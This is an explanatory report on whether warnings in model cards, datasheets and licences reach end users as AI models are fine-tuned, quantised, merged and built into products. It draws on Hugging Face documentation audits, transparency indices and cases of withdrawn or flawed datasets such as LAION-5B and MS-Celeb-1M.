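# Whether safety documentation survives when AI models are built into other systems

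## What is safety documentation, and what counts as survival?

Safety documentation is any document that tells users of an AI model or dataset about its limitations, its hazards, the safety tests its developers ran or the uses they permit. Developers usually publish it alongside the model. Most people use AI only through products, and the company behind a product has often taken its model from another developer, who may have made it by altering someone else's. The first developer's careful warning can be missing or out of date by the time a person relies on the finished product.

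### From dataset to end user

A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, expecting others to adapt it or build it into many products. When someone modifies a model, the original is called the base model and the result is a derivative model. A downstream developer is anyone who modifies another party's model or builds it into a product, and the end user is the person who uses that product. "Upstream" means nearer to the original data and model, and "downstream" means nearer to the end user. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI supply chain" for the network of people who publish, find, reuse and govern such models. A model's lineage is the record of which datasets and models went into it.

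Derivative models come about in four main ways:

- *Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of data, at far less cost than training a comparable model from scratch.
- *Quantisation* stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision, so that the model needs less memory.
- An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original weights alone. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one method, LoRA, inserts small matrices into selected layers and trains only those.
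- *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average.

According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can merge models on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and the work may involve only choosing a few coefficients. Someone can therefore publish a new model without the expertise needed to document its hazards carefully.

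The chains can also grow long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One family tree in the paper starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives. Developers made eighteen of these directly from Granite 3.1, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantisation. They modified only two of the eighteen further, but the tree still reached five generations.

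In a hypothetical case, a company publishes an open base model and writes in the accompanying document that it did not test the model on drug dosages. A university group fine-tunes the model to summarise doctors' notes. A hobbyist quantises the fine-tuned model so that it runs on an ordinary office computer. A software firm builds the quantised version into an application that summarises patient records, and sells it to a clinic. A doctor at the clinic opens a summary that includes a dose. The doctor needs to know that the company did not test the base model on dosages, but there are now three parties between the doctor and the company that documented this.

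### The documents and their readers

Two proposals from 2018 shaped most of the documents now in use. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's creators write its datasheet by answering questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should use it for. The datasheet is mainly meant to help the creators reflect on their choices and to help the dataset's "consumers" decide whether it suits their task. On Hugging Face the counterpart is the dataset card, a text file that appears on the dataset's main page. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* recommends that the card include any potential biases in the dataset.

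Gebru and colleagues compared the effects of biased data, which can spread through an entire machine learning system, to those of a faulty capacitor in a circuit. But they stated that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance. A datasheet informs people who use the dataset, but the proposal includes no mechanism for informing people who later use a model trained on it.

The standard document for models is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record of a model's intended uses, its training and test data, its performance for different groups of people, ethical considerations and caveats. They modelled the part on out-of-scope uses on the warning labels of food and toys, and gave the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). A hazard note is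 a specific warning of this kind, that a component fails or is dangerous under stated conditions. The sentence about dosages in the clinic case is a mild hazard note, because it reports a missing test rather than a known failure.

Both proposals also included readers who do not build datasets or models. Gebru and colleagues thought that datasheets might be valuable to policymakers, consumer advocates, the people whose data a dataset contains and communities affected by the resulting models. Mitchell and colleagues' intended readers for model cards included machine learning practitioners, software developers, policymakers, organisations thinking of adopting the technology, and "impacted individuals", who might use a card to pursue remedies. This last group is the hardest to serve, because a patient or a doctor can consult a model card only after finding out which model is inside the product,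 and the people who write the card cannot know every product that will use their model.

On Hugging Face, a model card is a README file with a block of machine-readable metadata at the top. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) provides an updated template for the text and a tool for writing cards without programming. The metadata can include the model's licence, its training datasets and, in a field named "base_model", the model or models it was made from. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site uses this field to show the base model on the derivative's page, and distinguishes fine-tunes, adapters, quantised versions and merges. The field holds only the base model's name, so the base model's warnings do not appear on the derivative's page unless the new author repeats them there.

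A system card is a longer report on a model or a finished product, usually written by the developer, that includes safety tests and their results. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised the concept, arguing that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product, so a card for the model alone is not enough. These reports have become very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas of testing, including cyber capabilities, agentic safety and alignment. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards, so Anthropic notes in each section which one it tested.

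OpenAI called its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) a "model card, rather than a system card" because other people would build systems around the two open models and make their own decisions about safety. The card also contains a real warning similar to the clinic's, which is not part of the weights that people download. After reporting the models' performance on a test of health conversations, OpenAI adds that they do not replace a medical professional and that it does not intend them for the diagnosis or treatment of disease.

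Two further documents set rules. An acceptable use policy lists the uses that a developer forbids or restricts. A licence legally permits people to use, modify and redistribute the model, and it may attach conditions. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the model card informs, the policy sets norms and the licence creates legal rights and duties, and they warn against grouping all three as "transparency". The distinction matters for measuring survival. Some licences do require people to pass on a text. Google's licence for its Gemma models, which Laufer and colleagues quote, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to supply a copy of the agreement. Many licences also require people to keep a notice, such as a copyright statement. But a copyright statement contains nothing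 about dosages, so a software firm could meet every condition of such a licence without informing the doctor.

### Two routes into a product

A downstream developer can get a model as a file or as a service, and the documentation is in a different place in each case.

With open weights, a developer downloads the model, runs it on its own or rented machines, and can modify it freely. The original developer largely loses control at that point. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. It adds that businesses will in some cases need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. The original developer also learns little about how the model is used. OpenAI says on its help pages that it does not receive the data people send to models they host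 themselves, unless they choose to share it, and that it offers no support for such installations. If OpenAI discovered a new hazard, it could revise the card, but it would have no list of the application makers who should read the revision.

The other route is paid access through an interface that the model's developer or a cloud company runs. The product sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, while the weights remain hidden. The provider can keep its own filters in place, change the model and write to its customers, so a correction can reliably reach at least those customers. The customer cannot inspect the model and depends on the provider's documents for nearly everything it knows about it. In the Claude case, a customer also has to know which set of safeguards its access includes before it can tell which test results apply.

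The routes sometimes overlap, since hosting companies also sell access to open models. Downloadable models are much easier to study because anyone can collect millions of model cards, licences and base-model fields from Hugging Face, while the contracts and internal documents of companies that buy access are mostly private. Studies of these public records show what happens to downloadable models, and their results may not apply to products that run on a paid interface.

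### Five tests of survival

A warning has survived only if it does its work at the far end of the chain. That requires five things.

| Test | A warning passes if | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | the upstream developer wrote it down where others can find it | the company's model card contains the sentence on dosages |
| Linked | the new system's lineage leads back to the source | the firm names the hobbyist's model, the hobbyist names the university's, and the university names the base model |
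| Carried | the documents of the new system contain its substance | the caveat appears in the university's card, the hobbyist's card and the firm's product documents |
| Valid | it is still true of the new system | nobody has tested the summariser on dosages since |
| Seen | the end user comes across it | the doctor reads it before relying on a dose in a summary |

Linking to a warning is easy to confuse with carrying it on a site where the parent model's card is one click away. For quantised versions, Hugging Face advises authors to use a separate repository, fill in the base-model field and document differences in performance. An author who fills in the field and writes nothing else has linked to the parent's warnings but not carried them. A developer browsing the site can still follow the link, but a doctor reading a summary has no link. Sometimes people copy a caveat without saying where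 it came from, and later readers cannot check it against the source or learn that the source has changed.

Validity differs from the other tests because failing it isn't always a loss. Mitchell and colleagues used two versions of a classifier for toxic comments to show how quickly a warning can become outdated. Version 1 performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 was more equitable after its developers had worked on the problem. A card that repeated the old figures for version 5 would have misled people. If the university group had tested its summariser thoroughly on dosages, it would have been right to replace the company's sentence with its own results. If quantisation had then made the model worse with numbers, the company's sentence would have been too weak, and copying it faithfully would have falsely reassured the doctor.

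### Why the losses multiply

Take all the warnings that upstream developers had good reason to give, and write R, L, C, V and S for passing the five tests in order. The share that reaches users in working condition is

P(survival) = P(R) × P(L | R) × P(C | R, L) × P(V | R, L, C) × P(S | R, L, C, V)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate after the first counts only the warnings that passed every earlier test. For example, P(S | R, L, C, V) is the share of recorded, linked, carried and valid warnings that users see. If four in five warnings pass each test, the product of the five rates is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Long chains increase the losses, because carrying is itself a series of handovers. The clinic case has three handovers, and if four in five warnings pass each one, only 51% would get into the firm's documents.

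Filling in the formula with one published figure per step is unreliable even when every figure is accurate, because separate figures don't show whether the same applications pass every test. Suppose that half of all applications carry the upstream warnings in their documents, and that half display warnings to their users. If the same applications do both, half pass both tests. If the two practices are unrelated, a quarter do, and if the applications that carry the warnings never display any, none do. With five tests, an overall pass rate of 80% on each is compatible with any survival rate from zero to 80%. A study that followed the same warnings through all five steps would narrow the range.

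The studies also cover different populations. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues examined nearly the whole site, and Ajibode and colleagues examined survey answers from 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them. The choice of population can change the results drastically. *Model Merging* reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on a prominent Hugging Face leaderboard, while Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative across the site. Both can be right, but one figure can't be substituted for the other in a calculation.

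No study appears to have followed a set of hazard notes from a dataset or base model to the people using a product. Researchers have mostly measured proxies, such as the length of a model card or the presence of a licence text. These can understate or overstate how much safety information survives. For example, a derivative model's card may be half as long as its parent's because the author cut the benchmark tables but kept a warning about dosages, while a card as long as its parent's may have lost that warning.

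## How much safety information do model cards contain to begin with?

A warning can be missing from a finished product because someone dropped it along the way or because nobody ever wrote it. The doctor in the clinic case can't tell which happened, but the two problems have different remedies. If a base model's card lists no limitations and a derivative's card lists none either, no limitations were lost between them. Any claim about downstream losses therefore needs a count of what the upstream cards contained.

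That count only loosely matches P(R), the share of justified warnings that developers wrote down, because nobody has a list of the warnings they should have written. Researchers have counted cards, headings and words instead.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found a model card for 498 of them (99.6%), an explicit licence for 425 (85.0%), safety-related content for 376 (75.2%) and a reference to an acceptable use policy for 106 (21.2%).

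Popular models almost always have a card, but it is harder to know how many of those cards contain a warning. Chae and colleagues label the 376 as having "safety-specific fields", but they describe searching for words linked to the twelve risk categories in a guide to generative AI by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The categories include information security, harmful bias, data privacy and confabulation (the invention of false statements). A model counts towards a category if its documentation contains at least one of that category's words.

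Many of the search words are ordinary. The list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability", and the list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that advertises a model's "reasoning capabilities" would therefore count in both categories, even if it never mentioned hackers or weapons. These are the two most common categories in the audit, with 288 and 256 models. An instruction to set up a Python environment would count under environmental impacts. The search also misses real warnings. Mitchell and colleagues' example of a hazard note, about texts shorter than 100 tokens, contains none of the listed words, and neither does the sentence on drug dosages in the clinic case. A match is therefore weak evidence that a card contains a warning, and no evidence that anyone tested the model.

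Searching for words is still a reasonable choice because model cards use different headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) collected 947 different section names from 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents of five leading models. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. The paper also graded the contents of the 100 cards. More than 90 described the model's architecture. About 65 addressed safety evaluation and about 60 addressed bias, but often only superficially.

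The count of use policies also depends on where a policy must appear to be counted. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500. Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would have nearly doubled the share of models with a use policy, to about 40%. But a developer who read both the card and the licence for a Qwen model would not learn that the policy exists, let alone whether it is legally binding.

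### The rest of the site

Audits of the whole site have found much less documentation. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, collected the cards of all 55,280 models on Hugging Face in July 2022. Only 39.62% of the models had a card with anything in it. Two of the researchers then sorted a random sample of 378 cards by hand. Most described the model, and about half had a section on intended use, but only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats. Only 28.48% of datasets had a card, and in a sample of 321 dataset cards, 9% had content in the section for biases and known limitations.

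In October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 models and 32,111 model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed all of the cards and found that the training section was filled in most often, on 74.3% of them. Limitations (17.4%), evaluation (15.4%) and environmental impact (2.0%) were among the sections filled in least often. Only about 7% of all models on the site, including those without a card, had a limitations section.

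The gap between 0.3% and 17.4% is too large for three months of change to explain. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sorted sections into the categories of the original model card proposal, while Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect a limitations section. A section headed "intended uses and limitations" could easily count as intended use in one study and as limitations in the other.

By July 2024 the site had ten times as many models, but the share of cards with warnings had not improved. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched 461,181 cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Such sections appeared in 14% of the cards, compared with 17.3% in the same search of cards from October 2022. About 85% of the sections had no substance, mostly because they still contained the default template text asking for details of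 the risks. That left 9,668 cards that stated a risk, or about 2% of all the cards on the site. Developers in a design study for *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool that helps to write these sections, said they usually concentrate on technical matters and often overlook risks.

Figures of 2%, 17% and 75% can all be correct, because they describe different groups of cards and use different definitions of content. Most models on Hugging Face have very few users. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 967,002 models that were at least six months old and not very small, and only 66,909 of them had two or more likes. Widely used models have better documentation. In Liang and colleagues' data, fewer than half of all models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The share of cards with a limitations section also rose with popularity, from 17.4% overall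 to 22.1% in the top 1,000 and 39.0% in the top 100.

The figures for popular models are probably the better guide to the beginning of a chain, since base models with many derivatives tend to be widely downloaded. The hobbyist's quantised model in the clinic case could easily belong to the other group. The two groups don't separate neatly into base models and derivatives, however, because the 500 most-downloaded models include some derivatives, such as smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training other developers' models on the outputs of its own.

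Wu and colleagues, who collected their data in February 2026, also looked more closely at 18 popular cards. A keyword check found content on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them, including the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, which has sections on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias. Two-thirds is close to the share that Chae and colleagues found, but a sample of 18 can't confirm it. Even if Wu and colleagues drew the cards at random, the true share among popular models could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. Their check also counted intended use, so a card could qualify without containing any warnings.

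### The developer matters more than the downloads

Within the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found that those with more downloads did not tend to have more safety and governance words in their cards. They fitted several kinds of curve to the data, and downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in word counts in each case (R² < 0.01).

The developer was far more informative. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the words, while Qwen cards contained few. Grouping the cards by text similarity produced several groups that matched individual developers. Companies seem to apply a house style to their documentation, whether a model is popular or obscure.

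This is consistent with the rise that Liang and colleagues found, because all 500 models in the newer audit are extremely popular by the site's standards, and a relationship can disappear when a sample includes only one end of the scale. Wu and colleagues compared a much wider range. The top tenth of their models by downloads had cards with a median of 451 words, against roughly 230 to 240 words for the bottom four-fifths. Longer cards are not necessarily more cautious, and the comparison can't show whether good cards attract users or popular models attract careful authors. Among well-known models, though, the developer's name is a better guide to the likely quality of the card than the download count.

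### Vague and usable warnings

Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of broad disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". That warning applies to nearly every language model and omits what the model card's author tested, how the model failed and which kinds of prompt made the failures worse. The safety card they propose would request these details. Without them, a downstream developer cannot check the warning or design around it.

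Two sentences that Liang and colleagues quote from real cards illustrate the difference. In one, someone who had continued training BERT, an older language model from Google, wrote that "it may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model." A downstream developer learns from this that the model is based on BERT, and can look up what others have found out about BERT. But the sentence doesn't name any biases, and the "may" suggests that the writer hadn't looked for any. The developer would still have to test for every bias that matters to the product.

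The other sentence, which appears on medical models, rules out a use with the disclaimer that the model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". The software firm in the clinic case could leave the model out of any feature that suggests a diagnosis, put the restriction in its contract with the clinic and display it beside each summary, but it would still not know how often the model is wrong. Disclaimers of various kinds appeared in 11.6% of completed limitations sections, but in 89.2% of those for the top 100 models.

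Technical limits can be even more useful. Some cards state a maximum input length, such as 1,024 tokens, and a programmer can write a check that splits or rejects longer records. People who later use or build on the system then don't need to read the warning.

Even specific warnings can miss the harms that are reported most often. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. The cards mostly covered bias, safety problems and technical limits, and under-represented malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of the incidents. This is understandable, since a developer can measure a model's errors but has to guess how others will use it. Chae and colleagues point to another common omission. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, and the new model can pick up the other's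 biases or habits of refusal. Cards rarely disclose this training in any standard way, so a downstream developer may have no reason to look up the other model's warnings.

### Developers who sell access

All of these audits concern models on Hugging Face, most of which anyone can download. For models behind a paid interface, the broadest public evidence comes from a regular assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 specific pieces of information about their flagship models. Eight of the companies did not release their model's weights. These eight companies scored as follows on two groups of indicators.

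| Company | Model | Risks | Downstream safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 60% | 100% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 60% | 100% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 40% | 100% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 40% | 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 20% | 100% |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 0% | 80% |
| Midjourney | V7 | 0% | 40% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 40% |

The eight companies averaged 27.5% on the five indicators about risks, which include whether a company listed the risks it had considered, and whether it tested for them before release and published the results at release. They averaged 82.5% on the five about downstream safeguards, which include whether a company recommends protections to outside developers and gives them guidance on responsible use. Customers were therefore much more likely to find advice on using a model safely than evidence of how it fails. Seven of the eight published tests of what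 their models can do, but only Anthropic and OpenAI published risk tests at release. All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit.

The five companies that did release their weights have a higher average score on risks, 40%, but that includes IBM's 100%. The other four average 25%.

The mean total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter, so the fall does not by itself prove that companies became more secretive. However, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

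Such scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. xAI tied for last in the Index with 14 out of 100, but Mamirov and colleagues, who gave most weight to safety disclosures and used language models as graders, scored it at about 80%, among the best providers. The two teams did not assess exactly the same models, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Many of the Index's questions are about training data, computing power and the use of a model after release, and a company can publish a detailed safety report without disclosing any of this. The table also covers only the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so it omits anything they have published about later ones.

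## Do warnings about a dataset reach the models trained on it?

Many of a model's faults begin in its training data. Training fits the model to patterns in the examples, including accidental ones. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many chest X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A model can score well on these images by detecting drains, then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) lists other such "shortcuts", including pen marks beside skin lesions and the traces that one hospital's scanner leaves in its images.

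Wrong labels and gaps in the data also cause faults, because a model learns from a wrong label as readily as from a correct one and learns little about cases the data omits. If the university group in the clinic case had fine-tuned its summariser only on notes from adult wards, the model might handle children's doses badly.

A model's user is unlikely to notice faults in its training data. The weights contain no list of training examples, and developers often test a model on a held-back part of the same dataset, where chest drains and collapsed lungs still appear together. Some faults, such as the use of people's photographs without their consent, would not show up in any test of the outputs. To learn of them, the user needs to know which datasets were used to train the model, and someone must have documented those datasets' faults.

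That documentation is often incomplete. Few of the dataset cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled covered biases or limitations, and newer audits of medical image datasets found similar gaps. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports that organisers omitted the type of scanner in 43% of competition tasks and the criteria for selecting cases in 49%. A developer would need those details to suspect that a model was using the type of scanner as a shortcut, or that the patients were an unusual group. *VIDS* (2026) gives four well-known medical datasets an average score of 0.4 out of 5 for documenting where their data and labels came from, but it scored them against its own standard, which the datasets' creators had not been asked to meet.

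### Finding the dataset behind a model

The largest study of the links between models and datasets is by Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*. In July 2024 they collected metadata for 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets on Hugging Face and tried to connect each model to the datasets and base models its owner had named. Owners had named a dataset for only 9.9% of the models.

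In 34,159 cases, the researchers could not match the name to any public dataset on the site. They suspect that some owners had deleted their datasets or made them private, and that other entries referred to data hosted elsewhere or contained typing errors. In another 1,416 cases, the dataset field contained the name of a model. The owner may have filled in the wrong field or trained the new model on the other model's outputs, the kind of undisclosed inheritance that Chae and colleagues warned about.

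Part of the problem is that people refer to datasets by names that can change. Hugging Face gives every dataset a unique identifier, but Stalnaker and colleagues found no owner who used one. When the account "ehartford" became "cognitivecomputations", the names of three datasets used to train popular models changed too. Other names are ambiguous. For example, "wikihow", which is listed as a source for some popular models, could mean a dataset of that name on Hugging Face, another collection of wikiHow articles, or text the developer copied from the website.

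Popular models were more likely to name a dataset, but most still named none. Among 187 of the most downloaded and most liked models, 56 (30%) named at least one, about three times the rate for the whole site. They named 107 datasets in total, and eleven of the links to these datasets led to an error page. Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that large companies may conceal their sources to reduce legal risk, in which case better forms and identifiers would not help.

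Datasets can also be built from other datasets. OpenHermes-2.5, a popular collection of training text, includes Open-Platypus, which is a compilation of other datasets. A warning about one of those original datasets would have to pass through both compilations to reach someone training a model on OpenHermes-2.5. People who compile datasets sometimes leave users to check the original sources. Five of the popular datasets in the study came with the advice to "refer to the licenses of the data subsets you use."

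### Licences and restrictions on use

Much of the evidence on what a model inherits from its data concerns licences, because they are easier to count than warnings. Stalnaker and colleagues examined 43,455 pairs of a model and a dataset it was trained on, and found 623 combinations of licences. The model and dataset had the same licence in 41 of these combinations. That count understates how common matches are, because two of the matching combinations (MIT with MIT, and Apache 2.0 with Apache 2.0) account for 19% of the pairs.

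A mismatch does not prove that anyone broke the rules. Many licences allow people to release new work on different terms, and it is legally unsettled whether a model counts as a derivative of its training data. The 27% of pairs that involved a dataset with the licence label "other" are more worrying, because a reader has to look for the actual terms. One such dataset, "emotion", is listed as training data for 1,766 models. Its card restricts it to educational and research purposes, but software that reads only the licence label would miss this. No licence label could convey what is in the card for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. The card has a long essay about authors who did not know that others might use their work for machine learning.

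Sometimes a restriction survives. Stalnaker and colleagues traced one dataset with a non-commercial licence to a model called Noromaid, whose owner kept the licence. Someone then merged Noromaid with a model under the permissive Apache licence and listed both licences. The person who quantised the merged model did the same. But Hugging Face has no standard way to show whether users must obey both licences or may choose one. A developer who assumed there was a choice could drop the non-commercial condition from the next model.

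In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found 21 collections of models on the code-sharing site GitHub that were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft dataset of faces licensed only for non-commercial research. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 had licences that allow commercial use. The sample is small, and the researchers call this analysis preliminary. But they also found developers who openly assumed that data licences do not apply to models, one of them "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did." A representative of Keras, a widely used machine learning library, told users that in general a model doesn't inherit the licence of its training data.

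The licence on a dataset's page can also be missing or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that traces the origins of AI training data, audited popular hosting sites and found that over 70% of licences were missing, according to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. A year later, Stalnaker and colleagues similarly found that only 27.6% of datasets on Hugging Face had a machine-readable licence. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues give DRIVE, a set of retinal images, as an example of a wrong label. The website Papers with Code listed it under a Creative Commons licence, but DRIVE's creators confirmed that they had never specified one.

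### Copied datasets

Anyone can download a public dataset and upload it again under another name. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues studied how this happened with the ISIC archive, a collection of skin images that researchers use to train melanoma detectors. In May 2024 they found 27 datasets explicitly related to ISIC on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The versions on Kaggle took up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much as the 38 gigabytes of the original ISIC datasets. Some uploaders had added useful material, such as outlines of the lesions, but several heavily downloaded copies, with about 13,000 downloads, gave no original source or licence.

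Copying can also remove the information that a developer would need to discover a fault. People who prepare medical images for machine learning often keep only the image and the diagnosis, and discard the patient's age and sex, the hospital and the patient number. Without patient numbers, a developer cannot make sure that no patient has images in both the training set and the test set. The model may then recognise patients instead of diseases, which would make its test score too high. Without age and sex, nobody can check whether the model works equally well for patients of different ages and sexes.

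The sites' own quality marks offer little protection. Kaggle calculates a "usability" score and uses it to rank search results and label datasets "well-documented". Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets that scored 100%, and some uploaders described where their data came from only in vague terms such as "uses internet sources".

ISIC may be an extreme case, and the study did not measure how often copies in general lose their warnings. A newer audit, *Dataset Collections* (2026), compared digital fingerprints of images across public 3D medical datasets and found widespread reuse. It published about 526,000 fingerprints, so a developer can check whether a dataset contains images from an older one even if the uploader gave no source. Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) presents a website that links medical datasets to later research about them. With both tools, a developer could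 identify the source of a copy and then look up research about it.

### Withdrawn datasets

A dataset's creators may withdraw it if a fault is serious enough. Peng and colleagues studied what happened after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in April 2019 and researchers at Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras. Both withdrawals followed criticism of how the creators had collected the images and how others were using them.

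Neither dataset's official page explained its removal. Microsoft's page contained only filler text, and Duke's stopped loading. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for violating research ethics rules, but not through official channels. The official copies of both licences disappeared along with the pages, so people who still had the data could no longer easily check the terms of use.

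Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each of two datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, or their derivatives. Sampled papers published in 2020 had used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times and DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times, which suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses in all that year. Some of this research was probably under way before the datasets were withdrawn, but much of the use was through derivatives, which were still available. Twenty GitHub collections still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

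In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes. They could not establish when, where, why or how the data was collected, or whether it came from real patients. They found 125 published studies that had built prediction models from these datasets, and evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. Eleven more became tools with a user interface, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, and two stroke calculators were still online. The models are also cited in 86 review articles. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, told Retraction Watch (*‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, 2026) that this had "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original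 data.

The other case was a dataset of photographs that supposedly showed stroke patients. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition, and some showed film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle did not remove it. He then traced four pictures to a dental journal, and Kaggle removed the dataset after the journal complained about copyright. As Retraction Watch reported in *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), the dataset's page now shows an error message with no explanation. Kaggle said it notifies the person who uploaded a dataset, but did not answer when asked how it informs the dataset's users.

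Even a published warning about a dataset can be used to defend using it. The tabular stroke dataset that Gibson and colleagues criticised is still online. In July 2026, researchers defended their use of it in a new preprint by pointing out that more than 100 research articles had used it. They had taken that figure from Barnett's work on why the dataset was unreliable.

### The case of LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers downloaded the images themselves. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, and that developers had used it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to 404 Media, the researchers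 found more than 3,000 suspected items, and outside experts confirmed about a third of them.

An earlier warning came in August 2022, when someone complained to Hugging Face about one suspicious entry, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. The Stanford investigation revealed the scale of the problem nine months after that reply.

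After the investigation, LAION acknowledged the reports in a public notice (2023) and took its datasets offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (2024). According to Data Phoenix, LAION had removed 2,236 links and strongly recommended that all users switch to the new version immediately. People with an old copy could also use the new metadata to clean it. The notice was clear and the remedy practical, but only for people who had the dataset, because deleting a link does not change a model that has already learned from the image. The Stanford report had therefore recommended that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

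Runway removed an important model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face in the week the cleaned dataset was released. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Its explanation did not mention the dataset.

Copies of the model remained. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* for one copy on Hugging Face opens with a notice that it is a mirror of Runway's "now deprecated" model, but gives no reason for the deprecation. The model card for a converted copy retains an older caveat that LAION-5B "contains adult material" and that the model is not fit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms. The caveat is true, but a developer could read it as a warning about legal pornography and add a nudity filter.

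It is also hard to tell which of the flagged images a particular model was trained on. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, was trained on filtered subsets of LAION's data, so knowing the name of the full dataset isn't enough. A developer would need the exact list of training images.

When Stalnaker and colleagues collected their data, a few weeks before Runway removed the model, 2,438 other models on Hugging Face were listed as based on Runway's version. No published audit appears to have checked how many of their cards mention the Stanford finding. If a card doesn't mention it, a user would have to notice that Runway's page is gone, find a copy of the model, read in the copy's card that the data came from LAION, and search for news about LAION.

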